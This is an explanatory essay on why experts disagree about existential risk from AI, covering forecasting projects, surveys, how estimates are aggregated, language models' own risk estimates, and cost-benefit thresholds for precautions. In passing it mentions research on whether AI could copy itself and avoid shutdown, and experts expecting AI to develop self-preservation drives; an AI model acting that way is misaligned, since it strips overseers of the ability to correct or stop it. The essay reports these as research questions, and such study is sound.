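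Sceptics have written less in academic journals about their reasons than worried researchers have. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position rigorously, so it takes the three arguments it examines from the popular media. This makes the sceptical case harder to assess, though it may still be right.

### Eight weeks with the other side

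The Forecasting Research Institute had the two camps work together to find out which beliefs separate them. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and is also reported in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

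At the start, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why the medians moved so little, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

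The institute also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. Without one, the worried group would become less worried, since AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The institute expected one of the strongest cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

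The groups also cared about different evidence. The worried participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's economic effects in the next few years, though people often bring these up in these debates. One of the most informative questions for both was whether others in their own group would change their minds, so the estimates probably reflected trust in colleagues as well as arguments.

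The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century, and disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected humans to stay in charge long after AI could do most mental work, because of physical limits and the many tasks that would still need people.

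This helps explain why the two groups nearly agreed about the next 1,000 years. But that question also covered outcomes less severe than an existential catastrophe, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which examined the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, also found that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. This is mildly encouraging because evidence can in principle settle disagreements about causes, though much of the evidence needed here may not arrive until AI is far more powerful.

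### Tools, agents and familiarity

Some experts may also picture different things when they think of advanced AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in AI or study it at graduate level, about 10% of those he contacted. He asked them to rate how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms, but not to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

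Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

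Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 1% may think it deserves attention and still consider 20% an exaggeration.

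People who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found a similar pattern for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea at least fairly well, though the paper's summary mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

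These relationships were weak. The strongest correlation between knowing a safety term and holding one of the main beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. For the best-known term, "the AI alignment problem", no correlation was stronger than −0.12.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation cannot establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms well and were much more worried than the others, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation. Even if reading safety research does make people more worried, that would not tell us whether the research is right.

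Field also tested cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning his survey respondents to read either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that did not mention extinction, and then asking for their views again. Opinions hardly changed, and he found no clear difference between the readings. A short extract may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the worried side's arguments well, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

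## How a wide spread of answers becomes one median

Long discussion rarely brings people's estimates together, so a single figure for the risk has to combine answers that still disagree. The best-known such figure is the 5% median from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Another common way of combining the same answers gives a figure three times as high. News outlets have also misreported the median in several ways.

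### What a median of 5% means

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and at least half answered 5% or less. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) correctly reported that a majority of researchers saw a chance of 5% "or greater", and it included the condition that AI first becomes more intelligent than humans.

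Other outlets presented the median as the risk itself. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that, according to the survey, AI has a 5% chance of becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. But the survey measured opinions, and the same article quotes the researchers' warning against relying on them. Gizmodo also used the number from the wrong question, since the median for loss of control was 10%.

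Readers can also mistake a median for a figure that respondents agreed on. The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* reported that 58% of the scientists believe "there is a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophic outcome, but 58% was the share who gave 5% or more. Since 38% gave 10% or more, only about a fifth of respondents gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%. One in ten gave at least 25%. The Independent's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance, but 48% was the share of optimists who answered 5% or more.

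The median also doesn't show how many experts expect extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the survey's 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, so about one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more. That share, about 5%, matches the median only by coincidence. The median would have been the same if all of those people had answered 6% instead.

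Some reports describe the median answer of 5% as the mean. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called it the "mean prediction", and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called it an "average estimate". The mean answer to that question was 16.2%.

### Five answers and three summaries

Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.2%. The mean is higher because an answer can be at most 5 percentage points below the median but up to 95 points above it.

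Forecasters often use another summary, the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds, take the root that matches the number of answers (the fifth root for five answers) and convert the result back to a probability.

| Answer | Odds | Odds as a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.0526 |
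| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.2500 |
| 70% | 7 to 3 | 2.3333 |

The five decimals multiply to about 0.00000031, and the fifth root of that is about 0.05, or odds of 1 to 20. Dividing 0.05 by 1.05 gives a probability of about 4.8%.

This is close to the median only because of the numbers in the example. The three summaries respond very differently when one person changes their answer:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
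|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% becomes 2% | 2% | 18.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 5% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
| 70% becomes 99.9% | 5% | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| 70% becomes 99.99% | 5% | 25.2% | 21.0% |

The last two rows are plausible. Grey and Segerie list the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, as 99.9%, and Scribner gives it as 99.99%. The gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it barely changes the mean. But the odds rise from 999:1 to 9,999:1, which raises the geometric mean of the five answers by almost half.

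### When each summary makes sense

The median is a good choice when some answers may be careless. Suppose everyone in a large survey believes the risk is 5%, but one person in ten misreads the question and enters a random number between 0 and 100. The mean rises to 9.5% and the median stays at 5%. But serious extreme answers have no more effect on the median than careless ones. The median is 5% if five people all say 5%, and also if two say 0%, one says 5% and two say 90%.

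The mean is right if you think one of the respondents has the correct view and each is equally likely to be that person. In the example, there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 0.1%, a one-in-five chance that it is 1%, and so on, so the overall risk is 19.2%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method using the case of someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%.

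How the answers are combined matters more when they are further apart. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a bridge collapsing today at 50% and another puts it at one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 32,000, which might seem safe enough to cross. The mean is 25%, and someone who cannot tell which engineer is competent has good reason not to cross.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when people hold different pieces of evidence rather than rival theories. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. For example, a finding that is four times as likely in a world without a catastrophe as in a world with one cuts the odds of catastrophe to a quarter of their previous value. The geometric mean therefore averages the strength of people's evidence.

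The geometric mean of odds may still be too close to even. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each learns of a different, independent finding that lowers their estimate to 20%. The geometric mean of their odds also gives 20%, but if they shared their findings, the odds would fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Some forecasters correct for this by moving the combined odds further from even, by an amount that depends on how much evidence people already share. On large sets of forecasting questions with known answers, the geometric mean of odds has outperformed the mean and the median. This is weak support for using it on extinction, because the usual scores barely reflect skill at forecasting rare events.

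### Which figure a policymaker needs

Some AI researchers know things that others don't, and some have incompatible theories of what advanced AI will do. As a result, no single way of summarizing their survey answers is clearly right, and each also has a practical problem.

The mean depends heavily on the minority who gave high answers. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points of the 16.2% mean. The other half contribute at least 13.7 points, of which at least 3.5 come from the one in twenty who answered 70% or more. Using 16.2% as the risk means accepting that these people are as likely to be right as anyone else. The geometric mean of odds is instead very sensitive to answers near zero. At least one researcher in twenty answered 0%, and a single zero makes the product zero. Analysts have to replace the zeros with a small number, and their choice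 affects the result. If 5% of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of one in a thousand lowers the combined odds by almost 30%.

An official making a decision needs their own probability, and other people's answers are only part of the evidence for it. The official can give more weight to the people they trust. If they give the two respondents with the lowest answers three times as much weight as each of the other three, the weighted mean is 10.9%. That is still more than twice the median, because a high answer raises the mean a lot even when it gets little weight.

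For many decisions, the share of respondents who gave an answer at or above a chosen level is more useful than the median. Any precaution has an action threshold, the probability above which it is worth its cost. Four of the five people put the risk at 1% or more, two at 10% or more, and one at 50% or more. For an official considering a cheap precaution with a threshold of 1%, four of the estimates are high enough to justify it, but only one would justify a precaution with a threshold of 50%. The median gives this information for only one threshold, the level that half of the respondents reach.

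On the survey's long-run question, 58% of researchers gave an answer of 5% or more, but only about 10% gave an answer of 25% or more. On the general question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 19% or more.

Because so many people answer in round numbers, the share who gave 10% or more can be much larger than the share who gave more than 10%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart shows that these are the shares who gave 10% or more. The passage cannot be right about the 51.4%, which comes from the question about loss of control, because the median answer to that question was exactly 10% and at most half of respondents can have answered above the median.

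### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of summary statistic can change a headline figure by a factor of ten. The Future Fund, a grant-making organisation, put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is built. In 2022 Bates, a health economist, entered "Dissolving AI Risk" in the fund's essay competition, arguing that the best estimate for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

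Bates asked 42 readers of online forums and a blog with an interest in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a series much like Carlsmith's. A computer then produced 5,000 artificial estimates. For each one, it took a randomly chosen respondent's answer for every step and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

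Many results are low because a single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers to the other questions can't offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total unchanged.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why nobody has found alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but finding none should not be surprising, because there was an even chance that none existed. The average is therefore misleading when the question is whether any civilisations exist.

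Critics in the comments objected that this reasoning does not apply to AI, because the quantity being estimated is already a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, anyone who hasn't seen the coin should put the risk at 18%, the mean of the two. One commenter showed that Bates's results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, so the overall probability would be at least 2.7% even if the risk in all the others were zero.

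Another critic made the same point with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with no way of knowing which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If you play many times with new coins each time, you will win about a quarter of the games. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss would then earn you $5 a game on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of only about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

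For decisions like this, the right figure is the mean of your own probability distribution. The mean of Bates's 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

Even that mean may be too low, because combining different people's answers ignores the fact that someone who is optimistic about one step is often, with reason, optimistic about the rest. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If you instead pick each step's answer at random from the two, the mean falls to 2.6%, because very few combinations consist entirely of the pessimist's answers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the geometric mean of odds was about 2.3% and the mean about 17.3%. Someone who trusted all of these respondents equally should therefore have put the risk at about 17%, more than ten times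 the headline figure, although people who read such forums are not a typical group.

After a reader asked about extreme answers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. In the comments, Bates only weakly defended the geometric mean as a summary and said the spread of the results mattered more than any single figure.

That broader point holds despite the criticism. Bates compares the situation to owning a house that might have been wired by a bad electrician. If it was, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and if not, it is 1%. An owner who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, but it would be better to find out who did the wiring first. The mean is the right probability for someone who has to act now, but someone who can investigate first also needs to know how far apart the possibilities are.

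### How published figures spread

People tend to repeat a survey's figures without saying whether they are means or medians. Grey and Segerie cite Wikipedia, among other sources, for a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. They also leave out the word "disempowerment". The 14.4% comes from the same survey as the newspapers' 5%, and the median for that question was also 5%. A reader who sees both figures could easily think that they come from different surveys or that experts have become more worried. Scribner instead lists the estimates of prominent individuals, which gives readers a sense of the range but doesn't show where most researchers stand.

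AI language models learn from text that contains many such figures. In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the survey's general question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range for it, the most likely of four causes, and a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk queried each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort, and averaged the five answers.

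| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 4.6 points |

The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, was five times as large for the researchers as for the models. Averaging five answers from each model explains only a little of the difference. Judging by how much each model's answers varied between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points.

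Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached their answers independently, so their close agreement may not be strong evidence. The survey question and its published results may have been in the models' training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train models to respond in certain ways, which may make their answers more alike. Kauk suggests that the 10% is roughly an average of what people have written, shaped by that training. In that case, the 241 answers are closer to one summary of existing opinion than to 241 separate opinions. Kauk also cautions that a model's output is not a belief, and the study used only one English prompt.

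Two of the results are harder to explain as an average of human writing. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. Capable models' estimates might reflect some insight into what AI can do, but price is only a rough guide to capability, and these models may just have retained more of the same literature. Newer models' estimates were no higher than older models' but were closer together, which could also come from shared training data.

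Kauk warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans. Someone who asks three chatbots for the risk will probably get three answers near 10% and may take their agreement as confirmation. Researchers could test whether the models' answers add anything to the published estimates by training some models without those estimates and checking whether they still give similar answers.

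## Why a probability far below half can justify action

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% thinks it very probably won't happen. They may still have good reason to support expensive precautions, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on the probability of a catastrophe, how much the catastrophe would destroy, how much of the risk the precaution would remove, and what the precaution would cost.

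### The threshold for a precaution

The argument's first premise is that an unlikely harm can be worth some expense to prevent. The second is that the sum worth spending rises in proportion to both the probability of the harm (p) and its size (L), so people should compare harms by their expected loss, p × L. The third is that a precaution should be valued only for the share of the risk it removes (r), so its benefit is p × r × L. Because money and effort have other uses, a precaution is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than its cost (C). Dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold: p must be greater than C / (r × L).

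Suppose a £20 smoke alarm lasts ten years, and the house has a one-in-500 chance of fire each year, or about 2% over the ten years. If a fire would do £100,000 of damage and the alarm would prevent half of it, the alarm's expected benefit is about £1,000. The alarm is worth buying if the chance of a fire over the ten years is above 0.04% (£20 divided by £50,000), so the owner should buy it even if the true chance is far below 2%. The threshold would be 50% only if the alarm cost £25,000.

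If two precautions pass this test but there is money for only one, the better choice is the one that does more good for the money. The cost must also include any benefits people give up, which matters a great deal if the precaution delays a useful technology.

### A worked example in American lives

For AI, the simplest version of the calculation counts only the lives of the 340 million people in the United States, leaving out everyone else, all future generations and property. American agencies already put a money value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk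 of death, not the price of any particular person. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

At that value, the loss of 340 million lives comes to about $4.8 quadrillion (4,800 trillion). A precaution that removed 1% of the risk, for example by lowering it from 5% to 4.95%, would be worth about $2.4 trillion if p is 5%, $48 billion if p is 0.1%, and $48 million if p is one in a million.

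The table shows the action threshold for precautions that each remove 1% of the risk but differ in cost. It compares these thresholds with the median estimates for 2100 from four groups: the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the superforecasters and the AI experts in its 2022 tournament, and the safety leaders polled in February 2026.

| Cost | Action threshold | Sceptics (0.12%) | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) | Safety leaders (25%) |
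|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.02% | Act | Act | Act | Act |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | Don't act | Act | Act | Act |
| $1 trillion | 2% | Don't act | Don't act | Act | Act |
| $10 trillion | 21% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Act |

For simplicity, the table treats all four figures as the probability that everyone dies. The sceptics and the safety leaders answered broader questions, so their probabilities of extinction alone should be lower than the figures shown. A fuller calculation would give permanent disempowerment its own probability and loss.

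The sceptics' and safety leaders' estimates differ by a factor of about 200, yet both groups should support the $10 billion precaution. Their disagreement matters for the other three precautions. The AI experts put the risk at 3% and the safety leaders put it at 25%, but this difference doesn't affect any decision that costs $1 trillion or less. Someone who agrees with Thorstad's estimate of one in five million would reject every precaution in the table, since the benefit would then be less than $10 million.

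The example also ignores timing. Economists usually give less weight to harms further in the future. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a loss in fifty years counts for a little over a third as much as the same loss today, which would make every threshold about 2.7 times as high.

### Limits on risk in other industries

Governments already restrict activities because of risks far smaller than 5%. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), normally considers a risk unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a one-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, or a member of the public more than a one-in-10,000 chance, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, a risk between those levels is tolerable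 only if the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has goals for how often reactors may have serious accidents. Its history of those goals, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, gives a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and less than one large release of radioactive material per million years. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, requires each kind of system failure that could cause multiple deaths to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators chose that number because they wanted fewer than one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours and assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 possible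 failures of this kind.

These limits are rates per year or per hour, while most estimates of AI risk cover many decades. The table converts the limits to risks over a century by assuming that each rate stays constant.

| Limit or goal | As published | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 9.5% |
| HSE, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% |
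| HSE, "broadly acceptable" risk of death | 1 in 1 million a year | 0.01% |
| HSE, industrial accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 2% per site |
| NRC, core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% per reactor |
| NRC, large release | 1 in 1 million a year | 0.01% per reactor |
| FAA, each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 0.09% for an aircraft that never lands |

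Spread evenly over a century, a 5% risk of extinction is about one in 2,000 a year, or five times the British limit for the public of one in 10,000 a year. Comparing the 5% directly with that annual limit would wrongly make it 500 times the limit. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% for the 78 years to 2100, which is about one in 2,600 a year and also above the limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit but about fifty times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. By this standard, even the superforecasters' estimate would oblige those responsible for the risk to take every reasonably practicable precaution.

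HSE designed these limits for individuals who face a danger separately, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. It is much stricter about the total number of deaths when one accident could kill many people. It considers the risk of an industrial site accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is above one in 5,000 a year. But HSE warns that this criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam, so extending it to the whole population would have little authority.

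None of the three regulators relies on the numbers alone. HSE calls its limits guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often matters more. The risk of dying from a gas accident in Britain was about one in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, already in the acceptable band, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks. The NRC decided in 1990 not to make its goals licensing requirements, because estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain. Its staff spent years trying to define a "large release" before giving up in 1993. The FAA requires that no single failure, however improbable, be catastrophic.

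The standards also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the specific exposure limits alone, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The comparison with other industries shows that regulators act before a disaster is more likely than not, but it doesn't establish how strict a government should be about AI.

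### Growth against survival

Like reactors and aircraft, AI is useful. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can choose how long to use AI before stopping for good.

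Another year of AI is worthwhile if people would accept a 1% chance of death in exchange for 10% more consumption. That is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. In Jones's calibration, the ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How long AI remains worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly the ratio rises.

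Log utility means that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. On that assumption, the ratio takes 40 years to reach ten, by which time consumption is about 55 times as high and the chance that AI has killed everyone is about one in three. If the benefit of extra income fades faster (a "risk aversion" of two instead of one), society should stop after about four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a risk of about 4%. At that level of risk aversion, the same equations imply that even unlimited consumption would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

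The result changes if AI also reduces mortality. In *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the paper, Jones (2024) finds that people may then reasonably accept large risks even if they care little about extra income. For example, someone with 40 years left to live, who would have 80 if AI cured most diseases, breaks even on expected years of life at a 50% risk of immediate death. This calculation treats extinction as the sum of many individual deaths, so anyone who also cares whether humanity continues should accept only a much smaller risk.

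The economists Growiec and Prettner accept far less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, and conclude that society should develop such AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. This limit is stricter than Jones's results even though the assumed growth is faster, so most of the difference probably comes from how heavily the models count the loss of everyone's life. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's on a more basic point, for assuming, without considering the system's incentives, that AI with the wrong goals will harm people.

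### How much to spend

These models treat the danger as fixed and address whether to use AI at all. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will build it anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

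If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). But spending removes only part of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%, and half of it cannot be removed. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He counts only the lives of people alive today.

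Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
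| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| Future people, equal in number to those alive today, also count | 29.5% |

He also ran ten million simulations that drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, with a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them, however, it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

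Jones's model also has a threshold for action. With his other main assumptions unchanged, spending the first dollar is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk is above about 0.24%. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. By this standard, neither forecast would justify any spending on the risk up to 2030. The experts' 1.1% by 2050 would exceed a similar threshold for that longer period, but the superforecasters' 0.03% would not.

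Jones cites medians of 5% and 10% from the survey by Grace and colleagues as evidence that experts take the danger seriously. These medians cover disempowerment as well as extinction. If the 5% median for the next 100 years covered only extinction and the risk were spread evenly, it would come to about 0.5% a decade. That would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP, although treating the whole 5% as extinction is probably far too pessimistic.

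### A precautionary principle for catastrophes

Some people prefer a rule to a calculation. The strongest versions of the precautionary principle, for example, forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects these versions because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both approving the medicine and banning it.

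In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should take the expected loss from a catastrophe seriously even if it is very unlikely, partly because people tend to ignore dangers they can't easily picture. Regulators may also pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid one, as people do when buying insurance, because a disaster that kills a million people can do more damage to a society than a million separate deaths. If they have no basis for a probability, they can sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. But Sunstein says they should also consider a precaution's costs and the new dangers it creates, and look for the cheapest way to get the same protection.

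In the worked example, a regulator willing to pay twice the expected loss would halve every threshold. The threshold for the $100 billion precaution would fall from about 0.2% to 0.1%, just low enough for the sceptics' 0.12% to justify it. The principle is much less helpful for deciding whether to stop developing AI, because stopping could be enormously expensive and might lead to many deaths.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

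One objection to acting on a small probability because the possible loss is large is that anyone could then demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that Bostrom later retold. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward in return. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance he gives the promise of being kept, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make the trade look worthwhile.

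The usual reply is that 5%, or one in twenty, is far higher than the probability in Pascal's mugging. People routinely take precautions against much rarer events, such as a house fire with a one-in-500 chance of happening in a given year.

The worked example also limits the loss to 340 million lives, so it can't be made arbitrarily large. At a probability of one in a million, the precaution is worth $48 million, and at one in a billion it is worth only $48,000. The problem returns if the calculation includes everyone who might ever live. Counting a trillion future people would make the loss about 3,000 times as large and lower the threshold for the $10 billion precaution to roughly one in 14 million. Even Thorstad's figure of one in five million would then be high enough to justify it. Whether future generations count therefore matters most to people with very low estimates.

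A critic can answer that the relevant probability is p × r, the chance that the precaution prevents the disaster. With p at 5% and r at 1%, that is one in 2,000. For a single grant or a minor regulation, r might be one in a million, and p × r would be one in 20 million. But if a hundred measures each removed 0.5% of the remaining risk, together they would cut the risk by about 40%, and a government that rejected each one as too small would lose that reduction. The comparison with the mugger is fairer when nobody can explain how a measure would help and its supporters rely only on the size of the disaster.

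### What a statistical life leaves out

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks to individuals, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. Multiplying that value by the whole population gives $4.8 quadrillion, which is more than 160 times the annual GDP of the United States and more than anyone could pay.

No one in the example has to pay that. At p = 5%, the precaution lowers each American's chance of dying by one in 2,000, which is worth $7,100 per person. At p = 0.1%, the reduction is one in 100,000, worth $142. Both reductions are much closer in size to the risks the value was meant for. Simple multiplication does give wrong answers for larger reductions, and Jones's model corrects for this by making each dollar harder to give up as people spend more of their income.

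The method also leaves out losses that only extinction would cause, such as the end of every culture and all future generations. A committee that advised the NRC in 1980 proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. For these reasons, the figure may be too low for extinction. An error in the figure has the same effect as an error in p by the same factor. If the true loss is a tenth as large, every threshold is ten times as high.

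### The cost of delay

Precautions that slow AI down could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 300,000 more deaths. The delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points, which is 300,000 divided by the US population of 340 million. This comparison doesn't depend on the money value of a life, because it weighs lives against lives.

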